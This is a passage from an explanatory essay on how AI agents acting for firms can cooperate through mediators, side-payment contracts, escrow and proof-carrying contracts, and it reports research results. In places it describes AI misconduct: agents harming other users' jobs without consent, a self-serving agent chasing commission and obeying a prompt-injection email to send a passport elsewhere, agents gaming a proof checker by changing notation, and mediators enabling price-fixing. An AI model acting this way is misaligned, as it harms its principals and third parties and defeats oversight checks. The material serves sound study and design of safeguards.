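| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game, the only one with three players. Contracts scored 0.88 in that game and mediation 0.47, on the same scale. In the three two-player games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediation 0.77, so CoopEval gives no reason to prefer either for an agreement between two firms.

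Mediation worked less well with the weaker models. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with a mediator and Qwen3-30B scored 0.58, while the other four scored between 0.76 and 0.87. These two models often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. In some cases GPT-4o worked out in its written reasoning that delegating was the dominant choice, then picked at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Some of the weaker models' proposals also failed to make delegation an equilibrium, especially in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. Contracts were easier to use. Players accepted the winning contract more often than they delegated to the winning mediator, and the choice that followed took less reasoning.

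Contracts move points between players, so a high total can come with an uneven split. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A firm that sends a generous or confused agent into such a market may give up its own gains to get the others to cooperate.

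The most encouraging result is that selection removes the more cooperative models when there is no mechanism, but removes those that fail to cooperate when there is one. If firms switch to whichever agents earn most, a good mechanism should get more effective over time. But the calculation only changes the mix of six existing models, none of which is among the strongest now, and nobody trained an agent to exploit the mediator. *AI Mediators* (2025) argues that mediation should also cover the design of agents, which is itself a strategic choice because a design's success depends on the designs it meets.

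### Agents that learned by trial and error

AI researchers were testing these ideas before language models could read the rules of a mechanism. Their experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts with no knowledge and learns to repeat whatever behaviour earns reward.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in several games. In one of them, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents all go for the apples and the supply fails. With formal contracting, one agent can offer another a payment for each square of river it cleans. In Cleanup and similar games, agents trained this way did about as well as, or better than, a single controller directing everyone. However, the payments took effect automatically, and according to the paper, agents in this setting have no way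 to break a contract. The experiment therefore doesn't test enforcement, which is where the difficulty for real firms begins.

The theory behind it also assumes that deviations can be detected. A contract can fine the right agent only if its terms depend on every agent's actions, or if each possible deviation affects the outcome in a distinct way. For example, a missing dataset points to the seller, but a corrupted one could be the fault of the seller's export or the buyer's storage.

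Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents alongside a mediator that could act for any agent that delegated to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents almost never cooperated without the mediator. When it was available, they delegated about 96% of the time, and it learned by itself to cooperate only when both had delegated.

Adding a third agent gave one agent a reason not to delegate to the mediator. In their public goods game, each contribution of 1 is doubled and split three ways, so everyone receives 2/3. If all three delegate and the mediator contributes for all of them, each gains 1. If one stays out and the mediator still contributes for the other two, they gain 1/3 each and the outsider gains 4/3, more than it would by delegating. The group then gets only two-thirds of the possible gain. With ten agents, a mediator that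 simply maximised its members' total achieved almost nothing (0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The fix was to have the mediator contribute less often when some agents don't delegate. If it contributes only 75% of the time when two of the three delegate, the outsider's expected gain falls from 4/3 to 1, which is what it would get by joining. Ivanov and colleagues built this condition into the mediator's training, along with a condition that members must do at least as well in the group as outside it. The score with ten agents rose to 0.83. In a repeated version with three agents, letting them delegate for ten moves at a time instead of one raised even the simple mediator's score from 0.15 to 0.96. A member then has to benefit only over the ten moves as a whole, not at every move.

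A mediator that punishes outsiders can also hurt its own members. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier et al., 2021) proposes a mediator that avoids this. Each agent submits the move it would make anyway and says whether it wants to delegate. The mediator then looks for moves that raise the delegating agents' total payoff without making any of them worse off. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit "defect" and delegate, it can move them from 1 point each to 2. A player that delegates alone defects, as it had planned. This makes delegation much less risky, but the mediator may need more information. In the paper's formal model, it can see the non-delegating players' moves before it chooses. In many real deals, that information arrives too late.

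### One agent for everyone

A third party might also help agents that aren't trying to cheat. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which every user had their own agent with a single agent that served all the users. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a full clinic calendar, and group orders and bookings. The single agent got better group results in all four. With the computing budget, for instance, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while one Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64%.

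Much of the shortfall had little to do with selfishness. In the computing task, agents in larger teams left more of the work to others. 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents took some action in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order received one user's special request at least 94% of the time, but had it in view at the decisive moment in only 47–67% of cases. A dilemma with two moves and known payoffs includes neither problem. Some agents did help themselves at others' expense, though. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

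This only partly supports using a delegated mediator. The single agent's users could not opt out, the agent saw all their requests, and the researchers had fixed the value of each job. Two firms in a negotiation share no such ranking and would not want their instructions in one place. Simpler measures also closed much of the gap. A lead agent improved the computing teams' results at every size, even when it could only give advice. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. A rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 bookings, while a plain rerun rescued 46%. Where agents mostly want the same thing, firms should probably try rules like these before giving a third party control.

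### Back to the dataset

It is easy to see how delegation would work for the $1,000 order if the cleaned file already exists. The buyer gives the mediator control of the money, the seller gives it the file, and the mediator either swaps them or returns both. The mediator is then acting as an escrow holder. Cryptography may make some of these swaps possible without a third party.

Usually, though, the seller still has to do the work. In the game, a mediator can "cooperate" on a player's behalf, but here cooperating means doing $600 worth of cleaning. The mediator could do that only by running the seller's agent, its tools and perhaps some of its staff, and few firms would agree to that for a $400 gain. If the seller does the cleaning first and the buyer then declines to delegate, the seller can't recover the $600. Both sides therefore have to commit before the work starts. The seller commits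 by promising to do the work, and somebody has to check that it does.

The mediator's advantage of never having to judge conduct applies mainly to things it can hold, namely money, files, access rights and passwords. For services, a side-payment contract is more realistic, but it needs a judge. It also has to distinguish more levels of performance than the games do. For example, a seller can deliver a file with no duplicate rows but 3% of its values missing. A contract that treats this like an empty file will either penalize small faults too heavily or go unenforced. CoopEval doesn't test whether models can write a penalty schedule for such cases.

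Another weakness is that CoopEval's prompts stated what each outcome was worth to every player, and firms seldom know that much about each other. A mediator designed around the wrong payoffs can ask a firm to delegate when the firm would earn more by refusing. This could matter a great deal for a year-long supply agreement with changing costs, but it may not matter much for a simple sale, since both sides know the price and a penalty above it is enough.

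### Cooperation at someone else's expense

CoopEval illustrates the traveler's dilemma with two sellers who set prices. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so selfish sellers end up at the lowest price, 2. Cooperation means that both hold out for 5. Mediation raised the average payoff from 2.19 to 4.00 and contracts raised it to 4.13, and the benchmark counts both as successes. Customers would call this price-fixing, but they have no payoff in the game. The models saw only numbers and payoffs, without the story about sellers, so the result shows that they can build and use mechanisms for fixing prices, but not that they would do so knowingly.

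Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, a worry that predates language models. *Mediators in position auctions* applied delegation to auctions for advertising slots, and economists including Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2019) later wrote about collusive bidding through marketing agencies in online ad auctions. An agency that bids for several advertisers is close to being a delegated mediator.

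The features that make a mediator effective for honest trade also suit a cartel. The mediator's threat to defect against anyone who stays out becomes the threat of a price war against a seller that refuses to join. Stability against groups means that no group of members can profit by leaving. The fix for free-riding stops a rival from staying outside the cartel and still benefiting from its high prices.

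The two uses look the same in the mathematics, which counts only the players' payoffs, so whoever runs or regulates a mediator has to ask who else is affected. One workable rule would allow mediation between a buyer and a seller but never between two sellers bidding for the same order. The mediators in CoopEval also had to publish their plans before anyone delegated, and a regulator could read those plans. Neither measure would catch a buyer and a seller who agree to clean the data in a cheaper way that exposes people's personal details.

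## How can a mediator help two agents settle on terms?

Unlike CoopEval's players, two firms seldom know what a deal is worth to each other. In the dataset order, the buyer hides its $1,500 limit and the seller its $600 limit, because the other side would use the figure to bargain for a better price. A mediator with no power to bind either side can still help by hearing both limits in private, proposing a package that neither side would have risked proposing, and ending talks that are making no progress.

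Human mediators routinely propose terms. In the private mediations that Klerman and Klerman describe in *Inside the Caucus*, the mediator made a proposal in almost 90% of cases, and over 99% of those cases settled. That rate probably overstates how well proposals work, because a mediator can wait to make one until both sides look ready to accept it.

AI agents seldom fail to agree, so they need a different kind of help. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and, before losses from delay, captured 95.4% of the available value. They took 2.98 rounds on average, against a benchmark of 1.25 for fully rational players. Because each extra round shrank the payoffs, the agents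 lost 21–34% of the available value to delay. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, though, and agents that trade offers in seconds will often lose far less.

Bad contracts are a bigger worry than slow negotiations. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagship models. A mediator that knew both sides' limits could block such a contract, but so could a firm's own program that checks the profit before signing. The case for a mediator is stronger for contracts with many linked clauses.

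### One draft, a hundred clauses

Two agents haggling over a price each know which way they want it to move, but an agent negotiating many clauses may not know its own ideal contract, because the value of one clause depends on the others. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) adapts a method from human negotiation for this problem. A mediator keeps a single draft and revises it in response to criticism from both sides.

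Their simulated contract has 100 clauses, each either in or out, which allows about 10³⁰ different contracts. An agent values a contract at

*U* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *Hᵢⱼ* *Sᵢ* *Sⱼ*,

where *Sᵢ* is 1 if clause *i* is in the contract and 0 if it is not, and *Hᵢⱼ* is a random number between −1 and 1 for what a pair of clauses adds or takes away. Each agent has its own *H*. The negotiation runs as follows:

1. The mediator starts from a random draft.
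2. It adds or removes one clause and shows both agents the result.
3. Each agent votes to accept or reject the change.
4. If both accept, the new draft replaces the old one. Otherwise the mediator returns to the last draft that both accepted and tries another change.
5. The mediator stops after a fixed number of proposals.

Klein and colleagues call an agent a hill-climber if it accepts only improvements. Two hill-climbers get stuck easily, as the dataset order can show. Suppose the firms have settled on $1,000 and are considering two more clauses. Under "early delivery", the seller skips its final check and sends the file sooner. Under "free corrections", it fixes any errors for 30 days. The clauses change each side's gain like this:

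| Clauses in the draft | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Early delivery only | −$100 | +$150 |
| Free corrections only | +$20 | −$50 |
| Both | +$80 | +$60 |

Both firms would rather have both clauses than neither. But the buyer votes against early delivery and the seller votes against free corrections, so the draft never changes.

An agent can get past this by accepting temporary losses. Such an agent, which Klein and colleagues call an annealer, accepts a worse draft with probability *e*^(−*loss*/*T*). The "temperature" *T* starts high and falls over time, so the agent accepts almost any draft early on and behaves like a hill-climber at the end. If the seller temporarily accepts free corrections, adding early delivery then suits both firms.

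The order matters, however. If the buyer first accepts early delivery, the seller is $150 ahead. Adding free corrections would then cost the seller $90, so a hill-climbing seller votes no, and the buyer ends up $100 worse off. The buyer would still sign, because a gain of $400 is better than no deal. The same problem occurs in the simulations. In this table, 1 is the best possible result for that agent or for the pair.

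| | Own result | Other agent's result | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hill-climb | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Hill-climber against annealer | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Both anneal | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

An agent does better by hill-climbing whatever the other agent does, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma even before they have a contract. An annealer could watch the other agent's votes and stop conceding to a hill-climber, but the difference in voting only becomes clear after several hundred proposals, and the first 100 already fix 40–60% of the final joint value. Starting at a low temperature protects the annealer, but the pair then does little better than two hill-climbers.

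The remedy is for the mediator to do the annealing, which means sometimes continuing from a draft that an agent rejected, but less and less often as the talks go on. The agents can still act selfishly. Plain yes-or-no votes gave poor results, so Klein and colleagues had the agents mark each vote as strong or weak. A strong acceptance counts 1, a weak acceptance 0, a weak rejection −1 and a strong rejection −2, and the mediator adopts any draft whose total is at least 0. This brought the joint result to about 99% of the best possible.

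Suppose that a change of more than $120 counts as strong in the dataset order. The seller's strong vote for early delivery (+$150) outweighs the buyer's weak vote against it (−$100), and the buyer's strong vote for free corrections (+$180) outweighs the seller's weak vote against them (−$90), so both clauses are included. But the seller can cheat by calling its objection to free corrections strong. The total then falls to −1, and free corrections will probably be left out. In the simulations, an agent that always exaggerated scored 0.93 and its honest counterpart scored 0.66, while two honest agents would have scored 0.84 each.

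Rationing the strong votes did not help, because an exaggerator could save them for the end. Keeping a running count of how often each agent had won over the other's objection did help. The mediator used this count to stop either agent from getting more than three wins ahead. An honest agent then scored 0.84 against an honest partner, compared with 0.78 for an exaggerator. Against an exaggerator, the scores were 0.81 for honesty and 0.79 for exaggeration. The limit makes wins scarce, and an exaggerator wastes some of them on clauses it hardly cares about.

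Klein and colleagues tested only agents that exaggerated always, at random or just near the end. A language model that understood the mediator's counter might find a more effective way to lie. In their contracts, clauses interact only in pairs, while real clauses can depend on each other in larger groups. Annealing needed about 800 proposals to settle, compared with 100 for hill-climbers, and every vote reveals something about the voter. Few human negotiators would tolerate casting 800 votes. Software agents can do it easily, but it is less clear that a language model would judge 800 nearly identical contracts consistently.

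### A limit that no mediator can beat

Even on price alone, a mediator cannot find every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller, one buyer and one item. Each side knows its own figure and knows only a range for the other's. If the two ranges overlap and every figure in them is possible, no procedure can have all of these properties:

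- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Neither side can gain by lying if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, once it knows its own figure.
- Nobody outside the deal puts in money.

Suppose the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best procedure that meets the last three conditions completes a trade only when *v* is at least *c* + 1/4. Two sealed bids are enough to do this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from earlier work by Chatterjee and Samuelson, the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, so the bid reaches the ask exactly when *v* is at least *c* + 1/4.

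The loss can be calculated from the distribution of the gap *d* = *v* − *c*, which has density 1 − *d* when it is positive. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average gain would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Starting the integral at 1/4 gives 9/64, or about 84% of that. The procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but they are the least valuable ones.

On a scale from $0 to $2,000, the gap has to be at least $500 for a sale to happen. The dataset order has a gap of $900, so the sale goes through at about $1,033. If the file were worth only $1,000 to the buyer, the buyer would bid $833 and the seller would ask $900. They would not make a deal, even though both would have gained at $800.

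A cleverer mediator could not save that deal. Suppose both sides play some bargaining procedure as well as they can. Now replace the procedure with a machine that collects each side's figure in private, works out what a firm with that figure would have done in the original procedure, and carries out the result. Giving the machine a false figure amounts to playing the original procedure as if that figure were true, which can't help because both sides were already playing as well as they could. Every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which both sides tell the truth. This result, called the revelation principle, applies even to procedures with private meetings, hundreds of drafts and a mediator of any intelligence.

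Getting both agents to report their values honestly takes more money than the trade creates. A buyer can always pretend to value the item slightly less than it does, so the procedure has to leave it at least as much as it would earn by pretending. If all worthwhile deals go through, a buyer with value *t* trades with probability *t*. Adding up the gains from pretending for values from 0 to *v* gives *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also keep 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the remaining 1/6, a subsidy as large as the entire gain from trade.

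A mediator that wants a profit makes matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that if the two sides can trade only through the mediator, its most profitable rule completes a deal only when the gap is at least 1/2. That halves the total gain, and the mediator keeps half of what is left. On the $0 to $2,000 scale, the gap would have to be at least $1,000, so the dataset order would fail. A flat fee or a competing mediator would give the firms some protection.

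Efficient trade may still be possible when one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold. If everyone knows that the file never costs more than $900 to make and is never worth less than $1,100, a fixed price of $1,000 always works. The firms could also commit to a procedure before either knows its figures for a particular order, accepting that some orders will then lose them money. That could suit two firms with a long framework agreement, but somebody has to make them honor the orders that lose money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) finds that efficient trade is often possible if the value of money to a party can vary with its other circumstances, which the theorem rules out. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) shows that when each side owns one of two assets that are worth more together, the extra value can make efficient trade possible.

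A reliable way to verify a firm's cost, instead of asking for it, would avoid the theorem's limit. Agents that reported their true figures even against their own interest could also complete every good deal, but then a principal would gain by telling its agent to misreport them. Hiding the bids with cryptography would not help, because the theorem already covers mediators that keep bids secret.

### Recommending and imposing

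*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) found that in one kind of conflict, an arbiter who can impose terms does no better than a mediator who can only suggest them. The paper is about war between states, but its model also fits two firms with a claim on the same $1,000. If they fight, legal costs leave $700. Each firm's evidence is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only that firm knows which. A strong firm wins the whole $700 against a weak one, while equally matched firms get $350 each on average. A strong firm therefore expects $525 from fighting and will turn down an even split of the $1,000.

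The third party's aim is to keep fights rare. It hears both reports in private, and for these numbers the formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the following plans:

| Reports | Arbiter imposes | Mediator recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | $500 each | $500 each |
| One strong, one weak | $625 for the strong firm, $375 for the weak one | $700 and $300 in 62.5% of cases, $500 each in the rest |
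| Both strong | $500 each in half the cases, no settlement in the other half | The same |

Both plans let some pairs of strong firms fight, because otherwise every weak firm would claim to be strong. A weak firm expects $437.50 whether it lies or not. Strong pairs make up a quarter of all cases and half of them fight, so the chance of a fight is 12.5% under both plans.

If the mediator recommended the arbiter's $625, the strong firm would infer that its opponent is weak, reject the offer and fight for $700. So the mediator offers either $700, which the strong firm has no reason to refuse, or $500, which leaves it unsure whether its opponent is weak. After an offer of $500, the chance that the opponent is weak is 3/7, so fighting would earn 3/7 × $700 + 4/7 × $350 = $500 on average. The strong firm therefore loses nothing by accepting. Against a weak opponent, it gets an average of $625, the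 same amount the arbiter would have imposed.

Without a mediator, the firms would have to reveal their strength to each other, so this kind of vagueness would be impossible. In the best honest equilibrium of direct talks, 80% of strong pairs fight, which raises the overall chance of a fight from 12.5% to 20%. The mediator's only advantages are that it can keep secrets and is willing to walk away. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator that can't commit to walking away may do no better than direct talks. A program may be better at making this commitment than a person who hates to leave a dispute unsettled, because its rule for quitting can be public and fixed in advance.

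*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the theory with a computer as the mediator, and people did not behave as predicted. They admitted weakness more often to the mediator than to their opponent, but peace was no more frequent. One reason is that the plan is fragile. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, an offer of $500 becomes slightly more likely to mean a weak opponent, and fighting becomes the better choice. Another is that players lost little by their mistakes. Two-thirds of the weaker players lost 5% or less, but together such mistakes caused many more fights. Language-model agents might follow the plan more exactly, but some of CoopEval's models had trouble delegating to a mediator, which is not a good sign.

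Whether a mediator helps also depends on what each side is keeping secret. Hörner and colleagues note that mediation had no advantage over direct talks in a related model, where each side's secret was its own cost of fighting rather than its chance of winning. Haggling over the dataset's price is closer to that model, since each firm's secret is its own cost or value. In the uniform example, too, two sealed bids did as well as any mediator could. A mediator looks more useful for drafting a contract with many clauses, or for settling a dispute that depends on whose evidence is better.

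### Stronger, weaker and obstructive agents

None of the theory so far accounts for one side having a better negotiator. Anthropic tested this by running its office market in four versions, one that decided the real exchanges and three for research. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody in two versions, while in the other two each person was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. The stronger agents got higher prices when selling and lower prices when buying.

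Liang and Xu found the same pattern within one company's models, but not between companies. When flagship models from different providers faced each other, Google's Gemini captured 67% of the value as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen, though highly capable, kept only 27% as a seller, the worst result of the three. The split depended most on the patience that the prompt announced for each side. A principal can set this to any value, and it explained 90% of the variation that the design could account for.

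A mediator that asks for votes or numbers instead of arguments might reduce the advantage of persuasive language, but it would not affect all models equally. When Liang and Xu limited the agents to numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while some of the Gemini models' results moved in favour of sellers. Even the choice of message format therefore affects who gains, which makes it harder for a mediator to promise neutrality.

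Contracts with more than two parties add the risk that one agent wants the talks to fail. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate a series of projects, each with five issues and four options per issue. A deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted no deal. The others kept trust scores from one project to the next and identified the saboteur within a few games. The scores raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the prompt told the agents how to use them. A mediator could use such scores on the agents' behalf, for instance by giving less weight to an agent that keeps blocking deals, but it would have to avoid punishing an honest agent that merely bargains hard.

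The same study shows why negotiations shouldn't be judged by how often they end in agreement. Without trust scores, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games when it did not reason first, but 67.8% ended in an invalid deal, where a party had accepted less than its own minimum. With reasoning, the figures were 95.5% and 14.7%. A mediator that measured its success by signed deals would prefer the version without reasoning, even though that version more often agrees to deals that are bad for its principals.

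A mediator can also help in a more modest way, by checking the form of the messages. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, placed a checker between negotiating agents. It sends back any message that breaks the rules of the negotiation, such as an offer after the deadline. The agents use Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's standard for messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting an agent to tools. In one task, two agents divided 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One agent valued A twice as much as B and the other had the opposite preference, so the best outcome gives each agent all of its favourite, for a combined 400 points. Splitting everything evenly is worth 300, or 75% of the maximum.

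| | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

These are average shares of the 400 points in runs where the agents agreed, which they always did with a fixed format. The checker made results more consistent but barely raised the average shares, and the smaller model stayed close to an even split. A mediator that privately asked each agent whether it cared more about A or B could have found the 400-point deal at once, if both answered honestly. The percentages come from two small models with 30 runs per condition, so they are weak evidence about current agents. The difference between checking messages and looking for a better package should matter for stronger models too.

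A mediator also can't rely on honest answers, even when its rules make honesty the best strategy, because the agents may not recognise this. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can gain by bidding anything other than its true value. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 runs, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once.

### AI mediators in human disputes

Most tests of AI mediators concern disputes between people, real or simulated. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated six cases from Harvard's negotiation training, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing all the human parties. GPT-4.1 rated how closely the parties agreed as the talks went on. The table shows by how many percentage points their agreement rose with no mediator, with a simple one, and with one that looked for misunderstandings, bad feeling and faulty reasoning before it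 spoke.

| Parties' attitude | No mediator | Simple mediator | Socially aware mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding hard topics | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No set attitude | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

The socially aware mediator helped most in relative terms when the parties competed, which is probably the closest case to agents negotiating for two firms. It did harm when the parties were settling easy topics before hard ones, so a mediator for agents needs a rule for when to stay quiet. Ratings of how intelligent an intervention was had no correlation with its effect on agreement (0.01), so a mediator that seems intelligent may not be useful.

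Language models played every part in *ProMediate*, so it is already a test of AI agents with an AI mediator, but the models were instructed to act like people and had no money at stake. A rise in a judge model's rating, which partly reflects tone and willingness to compromise, is also very different from a signed contract. The figures don't measure whether the mediator found better terms or whether either side lied to it.

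*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested an AI mediator with real people, but only in the private conversation before the talks. In the first experiment, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests, 20 of them with an AI mediator and 18 with a human one. Both groups became more trusting and more confident. The AI estimated what the students cared about with 36% lower error than the human mediators did, but 36.6% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the humans' messages. Students who talked with the AI tended to care slightly more about the issues afterward, while those who talked with a human became less attached to them. In a second experiment, new prompts cut the share of the AI's messages that affirmed the student to 16.8%.

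This tests one part of the mediator's job, hearing private limits, and the AI did it well with people who had no reason to mislead it. A firm's agent can skip the conversation and send the mediator a ranked list of its priorities, but it may have been told to misstate them. Skill at drawing out what a student cares about is little protection against that. The running count of wins in the single-text method is a better defence because it penalizes a false claim of strong feeling even if no one detects the lie.

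## How can a third party check performance and release payment?

After both firms sign the dataset contract, someone must check whether the seller performs. A third party can judge this only from what it can observe, and it needs different evidence for each kind of check: whether an action was taken, whether a result was achieved, or whether a claim about the world is true.

| What the third party checks | Example from the dataset order | Evidence it needs |
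|---|---|---|
| An action | The seller's agent ran the agreed cleaning program | A record of the run that the seller could not have forged |
| A result | The file has no duplicate rows | The file |
| A claim about the world | The phone numbers belong to the people listed | A source outside the deal |

A delivery that passes one check may still fail the others. A seller can run the right program on bad source data, or avoid duplicate rows by inventing every row. Contracts between agents will tend to tie payment to actions and results, because software can check those easily. But most of the file's $1,500 value to the buyer depends on whether its contents are true.

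### Escrow and self-executing code

With escrow, neither firm has to act first and trust the other to follow through. The buyer deposits $1,000, so the seller knows the money exists before spending $600 on cleaning. The escrow holder needs one condition for paying the seller, another for refunding the buyer, and a date on which it automatically does one or the other. Without that date, either side could freeze the money by refusing to respond.

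A program can hold the money instead of a firm. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program that runs on such a ledger. In an example from *The Agent Economy*, one agent deposits payment for a computation, the other submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the smart contract checks the proof and releases the payment. The agents have to trust the code and the network that runs it instead of each other.

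A smart contract can check performance well when the job is a computation. It can add up numbers, check signatures and read the time, but it can't inspect a hotel room or an electricity meter. It depends on an oracle, a service that feeds information into the code, for outside facts. For example, *The Agent Economy* proposes using oracles to report how much power an agent has consumed. If the oracle reports the wrong figure, the code pays the wrong amount.

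The dataset has the same problem, because the firms can't put a private file on a public ledger. They would normally record a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the buyer received the file the seller submitted, but not that the file is clean, or even that it is a dataset. Somebody who can open the file has to report whether it is what the seller promised, and this reporter then has most of the power the escrow holder used to have.

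### A proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* replaces some of this reporting with mathematical proof. The contract has clauses that must hold at every moment and a goal that triggers payment when it is met. The working agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment that holds the escrow. The agent can affect the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract, and it must supply a proof that each use of a tool cannot break a clause. Anyone may host the Airlock, because both parties use remote attestation to check which software it is running before they sign.

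In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa, on these terms:

- Bookings may cost at most €2,000, including fees.
- Every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- The agency earns €300, which the Airlock holds separately from the travel budget, once all three nights have confirmed bookings and the consulate has granted the visa.
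- The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The agency's agent is not very honest and first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for €260, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The Belvedere has no rating yet, so the agent cannot prove that the booking respects the rating clause, and the Airlock does nothing. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock stores the first answer. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books a night there for €900.

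Next, the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The agent tries to obey, but the Airlock blocks the request because the address isn't the consulate's. The agent also tries to collect its €300 while the visa is still pending, and fails. Once the consulate has granted the visa and the agent has booked all three nights, the agent proves that it has met the goal and the Airlock makes the payment, which the family cannot veto.

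The Airlock refuses the actions only because they would break a clause. It does not detect the commission or identify the email as an attack, so it would also refuse if the consulate really had changed its address.

The statement that the agent must prove has a fairly simple form. Let *s* be the state of the contract's records, such as the money spent, the hotels booked and the ratings received. *C*(*s*) means that the clauses hold in that state, and View(*s*) is the part of it that the agent can see. *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that using a tool with input *i* in state *s* could lead to state *s*′, during the call or at its end. If the agent sees *v*, it must prove the following for every active state *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*) true:

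At least one *s*′ satisfies *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), and *C*(*s*′) is true for every such *s*′.

The proof therefore covers every outcome in the tool's model, including a booking that fails halfway. Requiring at least one outcome prevents a call with no modelled outcomes from passing unchecked.

After the €900 booking, a second night at €1,150 could bring the total to €2,050, so there is no valid proof that the trip stays within budget. A second night at €500 brings the total to at most €1,400, so the proof is easy. A fixed limit of €600 a night would also protect the budget, but as the paper points out, it would block a trip with nights at €900, €500 and €500, even though that trip costs only €1,900.

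The Airlock writes the statement to be proved and leaves only the proof to the agent. The paper mentions agents that exploited a different proof-checking system by changing its notation, so that they proved something other than what the system was supposed to check. The Airlock also runs its own routine between the agent's actions to track the deadline and issue the refund. Since the situation can change while the Airlock checks a proof, the proof must also cover the changes that this routine allows for.

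### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem holds for every agent, including one designed to cheat. The clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes. If the Airlock pays, the goal was true when payment began. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by the deadline. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will finish the job, or that a bank will complete a transfer the Airlock has ordered.

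None of the seven assumptions behind the theorem requires the agent to be honest. Three concern the Airlock: that its checker accepts only valid proofs, that its software runs as specified, and that its own routine starts the contract correctly and never breaks a clause. The other four are harder to guarantee because they depend on the tools, the outside world and how the contract is drafted.

| Assumption | How it could fail on the trip |
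|---|---|
| The tool models include everything that can happen during a call | A hotel adds a tax that the booking model leaves out |
| The records continue to describe the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records show as held |
| The clauses and goal capture what the parties want | The agent books three nights in three different cities |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has a second login to the booking account |

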